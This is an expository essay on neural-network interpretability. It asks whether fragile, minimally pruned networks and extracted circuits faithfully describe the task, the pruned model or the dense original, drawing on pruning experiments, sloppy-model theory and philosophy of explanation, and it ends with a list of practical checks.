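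The removal measurements also allow a rough estimate of the damage from noise. Deleting weight $i$ changes it by its full size $w_i$, so near a minimum the loss rises by about $\frac{1}{2}w_i^2H_{ii}$. By the formula for relative noise, noise with a typical relative size of $r$ on every weight should raise the loss by about $r^2$ times the sum of all the single deletion effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found effects ranging from above 0.001 to below 0.000001. If a sparse model had 50,000 nonzero weights with an average effect of 0.00001, 10% noise on all of them would raise the loss by only about 0.005. That average is a guess, and deleting a weight may be too large a change for the formula to hold. Anyone with the full list of deletion effects could replace the guess with the actual sum, and could do the same for the dense models.

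Descriptive stability needs a different test, such as adding noise to the weights, scoring the old rules again and counting how many still pass. The account of the string-closing circuit should still pass, since it describes the signs of the weights and their connections but not their exact sizes. It would become false only if the noise reversed a sign or made another path more important.

### One model, a hundred pruning runs

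Drori tested whether the same circuit would be found again by repeatedly extracting one for the same task from the same model, changing only the initial setting of the switches and the order of the examples. Each prompt contained two names and ended just before a pronoun that should refer to the first name. In every prompt used for extraction, one name was male and the other female.

A circuit can solve these prompts by giving the pronoun that fits the first name, or by giving the opposite of the pronoun that fits the second. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish the methods, because the second method always gets them wrong. The full model answered 81% of these same-gender prompts correctly, so it can't have relied on the second method.

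Of 100 extraction runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits they produced got almost every same-gender prompt wrong. These circuits were small and accurate on the task they were extracted from, but they worked by a method that the model doesn't use. Two researchers who each ran the extraction once on the same weights could have published contradictory accounts of how the model works.

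Drori found other signs of the same problem. In one circuit, a node that fired for male names in the full model fired with the opposite sign for female names once the other nodes were off. In another, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes responded only to names. The extraction method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

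This happens because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. There are about $2^{261}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 5,000, so the choice can carry about 261 bits of information. Specifying which of two words should follow each of ten names takes only ten bits. With so many possible choices, a search can often assemble a solution from parts that do something else in the full model.

As Drori points out, the results count against the extraction method more than against sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averaging would have given more faithful ones, with around 100 extra nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The objection applies less to Gao and colleagues' account of nested lists, because they used it to predict mistakes that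 the unpruned model then made. A reader of Drori's post suggested another safeguard, switching off random or deliberately harmful subsets of the discarded nodes so that a circuit can't depend on one lucky combination of missing nodes.

### Across models and datasets

There is less evidence that a circuit recurs in a different model. Gao and colleagues found that a second, smaller sparse model closed quoted strings with a circuit that "qualitatively resembles" the first model's. They had trained the smaller model to imitate a dense one, using extra layers that translate between the two models' signals. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The sparse and dense models therefore share a signal for the type of mark, but training pushed them to match,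 so this isn't an independent rediscovery.

Agreement also depends on what one compares. McDermott and Parhi's masks from real and artificial images were nearly independent even though the starting weights were the same. Comparing masks directly makes even less sense when the seeds differ, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. Unit 17 in one network may have the same function as unit 203 in another, so units have to be matched by function before their connections are compared. Other methods of reading networks are also known to be unstable. For example, sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's signals in terms of a few active features, but those features change with the seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the method's failures.

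### A small network that seeds rarely find

For some tasks a minimal solution is known exactly, so researchers can measure how often training finds it. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A network with ReLU units and 25 weights, including offsets, can compute one step perfectly.

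Springer and Kenyon trained 64 such networks from random weights on a million boards each, and three learned the rule. The success rate exceeded half only when every layer had at least three times as many units. By the layer sizes they give, the tripled network has 85 weights, although *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) puts it at 69. That paper uses the lottery ticket hypothesis to explain the failures, since a minimal network has no spare subnetworks to search among. It also proposes a different activation function that makes the rule much easier to learn, so small size may not be the only obstacle.

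Successful networks were fairly sensitive to changes in their starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one randomly chosen starting weight and trained again, about 20% of runs failed. Reversing four to six signs made most runs fail. Adding a random amount between -0.25 and 0.25 to every starting weight made 36% fail.

Springer and Kenyon also reversed the sign of one weight in a finished network and then trained it further. About 90% of these runs failed to find the rule again. This is still a result about learning, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the finished network makes right after a change. Reversing a sign also isn't a small change, since it moves the weight by twice its size. Springer and Kenyon argue that the weights were small enough for this not to matter, but the standard deviation they give for the weights is negative, which must be an error. They left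 out the graph for small random changes to the finished weights because, they say, such changes had little effect.

A hand-made solution shows how a network can be hard to learn yet tolerate small errors. Let $n$ be the number of living neighbours, and let $c$ be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if not. The sum $s = n + c/2$ is 2.5, 3 or 3.5 exactly when the cell should be alive at the next step. The network can then work in three layers.

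1. Two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-s)$, which add up to the distance between $s$ and 3.
2. One unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{distance})$. This is at least 0.5 for cells that should be alive and 0 for the others.
3. The output unit computes $40h - 10$ and calls the cell alive if the result is positive.

This network is still right about every possible cell if all 25 weights are off by 2.5%, each in the most harmful direction, and the three-step description stays true. But if one neighbour's weight in the first unit changes sign, the network wrongly predicts that a dead cell with four living neighbours, including that one, will come alive. Some sign changes would also be hard to repair by training. If the 1 in the second step becomes −1, that unit never switches on, so the loss has zero gradient for every weight before it and training can't change them.

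Runs from 61 of 64 seeds failed to find a rule that is simple, exactly known and not especially sensitive to small errors. So if a solution does not recur from small random networks, that is weak evidence that it is fragile.

### Redundancy that no single weight reveals

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* why lists of surviving weights might differ between runs even when the function is the same. They distinguish the number of weights a network needs from the number of directions in weight space it needs, where one direction can involve changing many weights together.

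Their measure starts from the behavioral loss, which is half the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original trained network. The correct answers play no part in it. The original network differs from itself by nothing, so it sits exactly at a minimum, and the Hessian of this loss shows which weight changes alter the outputs most. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the eigenvectors of that Hessian, ordered from the steepest direction to the flattest. The method takes a reference point $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, such as all zeros or the starting weights, and rebuilds the trained weights $\theta_*$ from it using only the first $k$ directions:

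$$\hat\theta_k = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(v_j\cdot(\theta_* - \theta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,v_j$$

The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest $k$ for which the rebuilt network performs to a chosen tolerance.

In the unit that adds up 100 equal weights of 0.01, the only direction with any curvature moves all the weights together. Moving from zero along this direction reaches the trained weights, so the recovery rank is 1. Magnitude pruning without retraining has to keep 95 of the 100 weights to hold the output within 5% of its original value. If the unit has 1,000 weights of 0.001, the rank is still 1, but pruning has to keep 950.

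Matveev and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. They generated data with a random teacher network of ten hidden units and trained student networks of 3 to 20 hidden units to imitate it. Up to the teacher's width, each extra unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8. Beyond that width, each extra unit added 21 parameters but raised the rank by only 1.7. When they estimated from the data where the slope changed, they got 9.5 units, close to the teacher's ten. A student as wide as the teacher can already represent the teacher's function, so further units mostly provide new ways of computing the same outputs.

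The number of weights that one-shot pruning had to keep continued to rise past that point, whether the method removed weights by magnitude, removed whole units or scored weights by curvature. The extra redundancy evidently lay in combinations of weights, so deleting individual weights or units couldn't remove it.

The main comparison did not include retraining, and retraining changes the result. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each removal, the number of parameters kept by removing whole units stopped growing with width, but the two methods that remove single weights still kept more as the student grew. Part of the gap therefore arises because the surviving weights were not retrained to compensate for the removed ones, whereas in iterative magnitude pruning they are. In the unit with 100 weights, one round of retraining would close the gap completely.

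The flattening also has limits. With a very strict tolerance, the rank kept growing past the teacher's width, because many slightly curved directions began to count toward it. The rank also kept growing on MNIST, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, in networks with 26,506 to 152,970 parameters. Matveev and colleagues take this as a sign that width was still adding relevant directions. However, the networks' final accuracies were all between 95% and 97%, and each width had only one training run. The MNIST measurements also started from the initial weights instead of zero, which weakened the flattening in the teacher experiments. So it is uncertain whether the pattern holds outside small artificial tasks. Rescaling the layers can also change the rank, even though it leaves the network's function unchanged.

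A low recovery rank doesn't leave less to read, because each direction has one number for every weight in the network. Ten directions in a network of 100,000 weights take a million numbers to write down.

But the result is relevant to which connections survive. In the unit with 100 nearly equal weights, magnitude pruning followed by retraining keeps whichever weight is largest, and that depends on the seed. Two runs would usually keep different weights, so their masks would not overlap. Both pruned units would still compute the same sum, and if the 100 connections carry the same signal, the same description fits both. If the connections come from 100 different units that only tend to agree, the two descriptions will refer to different inputs and imply different outputs on examples where those inputs disagree.

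## Whether fragility counts against a minimal network as a description

The argument against trusting a fragile network as a description has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A minimal pruned network stops working when its weights change slightly.
2. The reader's description of the network comes from those weights.
3. A sound description should survive changes that small.
4. The description is therefore unsound.

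The premise that sparse networks are more fragile than dense ones is only partly true. When the weights are rounded, bit flips reduce accuracy more in pruned networks than in dense ones. But Timpl and colleagues found that among networks with the same number of weights, sparser ones tolerate noise better, up to a certain level of sparsity.

Even if pruned networks were always more fragile, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because premise 1 is about whether the network's outputs stay correct, while premise 3 is about whether the description stays true. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of the string-closing circuit depends only on connections and signs, so it could stay true even if noise made the model close strings badly.

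So the argument applies only to descriptions that depend on the exact sizes of the weights. For those, the question is whether premise 3 is too strict.

### How much an explanation has to withstand

Philosophers of science have asked how far an explanation may depend on background conditions. Much of this work starts from Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), and *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) sets out the resulting view. Explaining an event by its cause requires a general causal claim that holds in at least some background conditions, including the actual ones. "The car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal" is adequate even though it would fail if the pedal had come loose. An explanation is better if it is stable, meaning that it holds in many conditions, but it need not be stable to be adequate.

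By this standard, premise 3 is too strong. A description has to be true only of the actual conditions, which here are the stored weights, and the reader knows those exactly.

Stability still has value, and Blanchard and colleagues divide it into breadth and guidance. A claim is broader if it holds under more conditions. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", because bungee-jumping also requires money and somewhere to jump. A claim gives more guidance if it specifies the conditions it needs. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but readers also learn from it that the other kind of cholesterol is harmless.

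Fragility reduces a description's breadth, the range of conditions under which it holds, but not its guidance, the information it gives about those conditions. A reader can write "this unit compares its two inputs, provided that their weights match to within 1%", and can find that limit by shifting the weights until the comparison fails. Blanchard and colleagues distinguished breadth from guidance for causal explanation in general, so applying the distinction to weights is an extension, but it shows how to describe a fragile network honestly.

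They also give an example of how many digits a description should include. "The room was below 0 °C" is a better explanation of why water froze than "the room was at −17.3 °C", because the exact temperature below freezing made no difference. Similarly, if a network works equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.5 and 1, that range is a better description than 0.731. In a fragile network the range is narrower, so the description needs more digits, but it is only slightly longer because a hundredfold rise in curvature adds about one decimal digit per weight.

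Woodward (2023), in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, describes a related idea called conditional irrelevance. Molecules affect how a fluid flows, but once its pressure, density and velocity are fixed, further differences between molecules hardly change the large-scale flow, so one can describe the flow without describing the molecules. How well this works is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to explain. For a network, the test would be whether details of the weights that the description leaves out still affect the outputs once everything in the description is fixed.

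### Programs also break easily

A computer program is a counterexample to premise 3. Changing one "less than" sign to "greater than" can make a sorting program put a list in the wrong order, but a programmer can still read the original program and correctly explain how it works.

The analogy with programs is weaker than it looks because a programming language has rules that determine which differences between discrete symbols matter, and no such rules exist for weights. A reader who sees a weight of 0.731 can't tell without an experiment whether 0.7 would work or whether the value must be as precise as 0.7312. The same problem arises when a program contains the constant 0.731 and no comment explains it.

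A number can be both sensitive and easy to explain. The hand-set adding network with 36 parameters uses the natural logarithm of 10, and rounding this to 2.3 makes the network misorder large numbers. But the phrase "natural logarithm of 10" specifies every digit, and a reader can work out why the network needs that value. Fragility therefore counts against a network as a description only when the reader can't give a reason for the digits that affect its behavior, however many there are.

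Gao and colleagues raise the same problem for the signals inside a network. If a node switches on for a certain concept but its strength varies, a full explanation must also account for the strength or show that it doesn't matter. In their tests with two-valued nodes, models of the same total size generally performed worse when they had fewer nonzero weights, although their circuits were smaller. If this noisy pattern holds, the sizes of signals matter more in extremely sparse networks, and the network with the fewest connections is not necessarily the one most like a program.

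### When every remaining part is needed

One can also take sensitivity as a good sign. If the network fails unless a weight is close to 0.731, the task seems to determine that value, whereas a reader learns almost nothing about the task from a weight that could have any of a thousand values. One would expect every weight in a network without redundant parts to be this constrained.

Research on "sloppy" models makes this idea precise. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews scientific models with many adjustable parameters. Data typically determine a few "stiff" combinations of these parameters tightly and leave the other, "sloppy" combinations almost free. Seventeen models from systems biology all show this pattern.

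Their simplest example is a sum of decaying signals, $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$. Suppose the decay rates are 1 and 1.2. Lowering the first by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 changes the sum by at most about 0.006 at any time. Raising both by 0.05 changes it by up to 0.033. Measurements of the sum therefore determine the overall decay rate much more precisely than either individual rate.

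The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Fisher information matrix. For a model fitted by least squares, it is the Hessian of the fitting error when the model matches the data perfectly. Matveev and colleagues calculate the same matrix, up to a constant factor, for neural networks.

Transtrum and colleagues describe a way to remove the sloppy combinations, called the manifold boundary approximation method:

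1. Find the combination of parameters that least affects the model's predictions.
2. Follow it until it reaches a limit, where one or more parameters become zero or infinite.
3. Write down the simpler model that holds at this limit, which has one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original, then repeat.

This method resembles iterative magnitude pruning, which also removes what seems least important, adjusts the rest and repeats. It reduced a model of how cells respond to a growth signal from 48 parameters and 29 differential equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is "notably not sloppy". In *Sloppy nuclear energy density functionals* (2016), physicists reduced a model of nuclear matter until the data tightly constrained every remaining combination of parameters.

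These results support the view that a reduced model can be sensitive because it contains only what the data require. They don't show that reduction makes a model more fragile, and in one important case it does the opposite. The cell model contains reactions whose speed depends on the concentrations $[A]$ and $[B]$ as

$$\frac{k\,[A][B]}{K_M + [A]} \;\approx\; \frac{k}{K_M}\,[A][B] \quad\text{when } K_M \text{ is much larger than } [A]$$

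Only the ratio of $k$ to $K_M$ matters here, so multiplying both by ten changes almost nothing. The reduced model stores this ratio as a single parameter. A 10% error in that parameter puts the ratio off by 10%, whereas independent 10% errors in $k$ and $K_M$ typically put it off by about 14%. Another parameter of the reduced model replaces seven that the original model multiplies and divides. Independent 10% errors in all seven would typically put their combination off by about 26%.

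The dense unit with 100 weights behaves differently because it adds its weights, so their relative errors partly average out. Removing this redundancy makes a network more sensitive to relative noise, while removing redundancy in a chain of multiplications makes it less sensitive. Networks contain both kinds, since units add their inputs and successive layers multiply weights along each path. The overall effect of pruning is therefore hard to predict from the amount of redundancy alone.

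The comparison with sloppy models is also limited because their reduction method can merge several parameters into one, whereas magnitude pruning can only delete weights one by one. Matveev and colleagues found redundancy in combinations of weights that such deletion didn't remove. A network that can't lose another weight may therefore still have sloppy combinations, in which case the task hasn't fixed all its weights.

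*Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016) lists artificial neural networks among the models to which its reduction method could apply. The method is therefore a possible alternative to pruning, but this isn't evidence that pruned networks have the same properties as models reduced by this method.

A tightly constrained model is not necessarily the only small model that works. Transtrum and colleagues note that their method explores only some of the possible simplifications. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) describes the method as finding simplified models for a particular dataset, so the result also depends on the data. A sensitive weight in a small network may therefore have its value because of the task, the data, or the particular pruning steps that produced the network.

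### Large weights that cancel

A network can be sensitive for a reason that has little to do with the task. Suppose a unit receives the same signal through two connections with weights of 51 and −50. When the signal is 1, the output is 1. If each weight has an independent error of 1%, the output is typically off by 0.7. A single weight of 1 would give the same output, and a 1% error in it would change that output by only 0.01.

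The task determines only the sum of the two weights. Changing them from 51 and −50 to 61 and −60 leaves every output the same, so their individual values carry no information about the task. In the language of sloppy models, the sum is stiff and the individual sizes are sloppy. The network is therefore still redundant, even though it is fragile. Any pruning method that evaluates weights one at a time would rate both as essential, because deleting either would change the output by at least 50.

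A simple ratio detects such cancellation. For a unit with weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, compute

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i\right|}$$

If every weight is off by at most a fraction $r$, the sum changes by at most a fraction $\kappa r$. The ratio $\kappa$ is 101 for the pair of weights and 1 for the single weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change $\kappa$, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects raw curvature.

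The balance between large, opposite weights can serve a purpose even when the ratio is high. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.52, and the task depends on the difference. Weights of −50 and 50 turn that difference into an output of 1. A 1% error in one weight changes the output by about 0.25, so the unit is fragile, but the weights are large and opposite because the unit compares the two pixels and magnifies their difference. Distinguishing this from an accidental balance requires examining the signals. If they differ in ways that matter for the task, the balance is part of the explanation. If they are always equal, the balance explains nothing, and a single weight can replace both.

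Ordinary training probably seldom leaves large cancelling weights on identical signals, because weight decay shrinks them. Two weights of 0.5 give the same output as a large positive and a large negative weight that sum to 1, at a tiny fraction of the penalty. Signals that are almost equal are a more realistic problem, because the network may be using small differences between them that matter only for the training examples.

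### Three voters pruned to one

A stronger version of the worry concerns the dense network. If it tolerates damage and its pruned version doesn't, then pruning removed a real property of the original. A description of the pruned network can't explain that tolerance, and it may also get the dense network's mechanism wrong.

Suppose a dense network has three units that detect closed loops in handwritten digits, each by a separate route. Their outputs, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, are 1 for a loop and 0 otherwise. The output unit computes $2(v_1+v_2+v_3)-3$ and reports a loop if the result is positive, so it takes a majority vote. The three detectors agree on every test image. Pruning removes the second and third, and retraining changes the output unit to $2v_1-1$, which gives the same answer on every test image. "Reports what the first detector finds" is a complete and true description of the pruned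 network, but it is false of the dense one.

If faults make each detector wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for the pruned network.

Only the failure of a whole detector reveals this difference. Small errors in the output unit's weights and subtracted constant wouldn't. In the worst case, every weight that supports a loop shrinks by a fraction $r$ and the constant grows by the same fraction. When all three detectors report a loop, the dense network's sum becomes $6(1-r)-3(1+r) = 3-9r$ and the pruned network's becomes $2(1-r)-(1+r) = 1-3r$. Both stay positive until $r$ reaches 1/3. When no detector reports a loop, both sums stay negative. The pruned network is therefore not fragile in the sense of premise 1, but it misdescribes how the original worked.

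The detectors never disagree on a real image, so the vote never changes an answer in normal use, and someone interested only in how the network handles real images could reasonably ignore it. But Blanchard and colleagues describe a view, due to Hitchcock and Woodward, that one explanation is deeper than another if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. By that test, the majority account explains the dense network better, because it correctly predicts that switching off the first detector would have no effect.

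This matters to anyone who wants to change the dense network, because switching off the detector that survived pruning wouldn't stop the original network from recognising loops. Transtrum and colleagues make a similar point about simplified models in biology. Drugs act on particular proteins, so a simplified model has limited use if nobody can connect its parameters back to those proteins.

The detectors might also disagree on some real images. If each were independently wrong on 5% of images, the majority would be wrong on 0.7%. Pruning to one detector would then raise the error rate to 5% unless retraining made up the difference. So pruning can hide a vote most completely when the vote corrects internal faults but doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. But not every dense network contains such a vote, as Segee and Carter's unpruned networks showed.

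Gao and colleagues found something similar in a real model. In the model that counts nested brackets, two attention layers write the list depth to the same channel, and their signals rise and fall together. To test whether the later layer adds anything, they replaced its signal with a linear function of the earlier one. The loss on general text rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the later signal. The earlier layer therefore accounts for a little over four fifths of the later one's contribution. They then removed the later layer from the circuit and strengthened the earlier one to compensate, "mostly for simplicity".

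The simplified circuit therefore counts depth in one layer where the model uses two. Gao and colleagues warn that merging components this way can hide superposition, in which one component carries several signals. They also record exactly what they merged, so readers can't mistake the simplified circuit for the whole mechanism.

These two layers may not protect against errors the way a majority vote among three components would. One attention head in the later layer largely repeats the earlier layer's calculation, but another copies the earlier layer's result, so it would also be wrong if the earlier layer failed. Components that carry the same signal may be backups, or one may depend on the other. Removing the earlier one would show which.

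### What the description is about

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say whether they are describing the task, the pruned network or the dense original.

Fragility matters least when a minimal network is treated as a description of the task. If someone finds a short procedure in a pruned network that recognises digits, anyone can write out that procedure and test it without the network. If it works, this shows that the task can be done that way, but not that it must be. The result holds even if the network was an accident of one pruning run.

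If a description is of the pruned network itself, fragility means that it must give the weights to more digits or state more conditions. This may make the description tedious, but it doesn't make it false, and the reader can still check it against every weight.

Claims about the original dense network need further evidence because pruning and retraining both change it. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) points out that every approximation discards part of a model, so one must first decide which behaviours to preserve. Pruning usually preserves accuracy on ordinary examples, but a loss of fault tolerance is unsurprising if the method isn't designed to preserve that too.

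Transtrum and colleagues give an example from physics. Two kinds of particle can take random steps by very different rules, yet after many steps they spread out in the same way. The diffusion equation describes that spread correctly for both and contains no information about the individual steps. A pruned network can likewise reproduce a dense network's outputs without sharing its mechanism. But the pruned network is easier to misread than the diffusion equation, because its units and connections look like parts of the original.

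Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share recurring circuit patterns. As preliminary evidence, they report that the same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds of model to predict, with a correlation about as strong as that between dense models trained from different seeds. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as when a single loop detector gives the same answer as a vote of three on every test image. Their experiment on the signal for quotation marks is better evidence of a shared mechanism, though they had trained those two models to match.

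### Four cases side by side

The table compares four small networks, with the size of error each can take and what a description of it is worth.

| Network | Effect of small weight errors | As a description of the pruned network | As a description of the dense original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, replacing 100 of 0.01 | A 10% error changes the output by 10% | "Copies its input" is true | Right about the function, but omits how the work was spread out |
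| One voter, left from three | None until errors reach a third | True and complete | Wrong about the mechanism |
| A network that survives rounding to whole numbers | None from errors as small as the rounding | Short and easy to check | Unknown without further tests |
| Weights of 51 and −50 on the same signal | 1% errors change the output by about 70% | The sizes are correct but arbitrary | The function may carry over, but the sizes probably don't |

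The most fragile network does not have the most misleading description. In the last row, the two large weights are uninformative individually, but "copies its input" is still a good summary of what they do together. The single voter tolerates sizeable errors but misrepresents the original. It consists of whole numbers, 2 and −1, so the rounding test wouldn't detect this mistake.

The single weight in the first row is the mildest case of fragility, because its description would mislead only someone who wanted to know how a fault affects the dense unit.

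### Checks before trusting a minimal network

Each way in which a description can go wrong suggests a check. The first four need only the pruned network.

1. Find how far the weights can move. Add noise in proportion to each weight's size until accuracy falls, and report that level with the description. If the description depends on a particular balance, shift those weights on their own and state how closely they must match.
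2. Redraw whatever the description leaves out. If it gives only connections and signs, keep those and choose the sizes at random from the same layer. If the network fails, the sizes contain information that the description lacks. Sulyok and colleagues' shuffling test was close to this.
3. Round the weights more and more coarsely. This shows how many digits matter, and the reader can then look for a reason behind them, such as a formula or a symmetry.
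4. Calculate $\kappa$ for each unit on ordinary inputs. Where it is high, compare the signals that cancel. If they are nearly identical, try replacing them with one connection and retraining.
5. Remove the corresponding parts from the dense network. If it still works, look for a backup and remove parts in pairs. In the three-voter network, removing any one detector changes nothing, but with any two gone the output unit can never report a loop. A circuit of 12 nodes has 66 pairs, which is few enough to test them all.
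6. Prune again with other seeds and match the surviving units by what they do. If one run keeps the first loop detector and another keeps the second, the dense network probably contains both. Disagreement between runs can therefore reveal redundancy that a single pruned network can't.
7. Use the description to predict mistakes on new inputs, especially where another plausible mechanism would give a different answer. Drori's prompts with two names of the same gender are an example.

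The second check resembles causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that Gao and colleagues discuss. It requires that performance stay the same when a node's value is swapped for another that supposedly means the same thing. Performance should also stay the same when a supposedly unimportant node is given any value it takes on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. They used a weaker test, fixing the unimportant nodes at their averages, and argue that forcing a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than help it. Drori's misleading circuits, which came from setting nodes to zero, are a reason to check that assumption for each circuit.

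For a network of 1,500 weights, the first four checks would take a computer very little time, but repeating the pruning requires much more computation. Reducing a LeNet-5 with 431,080 weights to fewer than 1,500 by iterative magnitude pruning takes 26 rounds at the usual 20% per round, so ten repeats would need 260 training runs. That is practical for a digit classifier, but for a large language model a reader would probably have to rely on removing parts from the dense network and testing predictions on new inputs.
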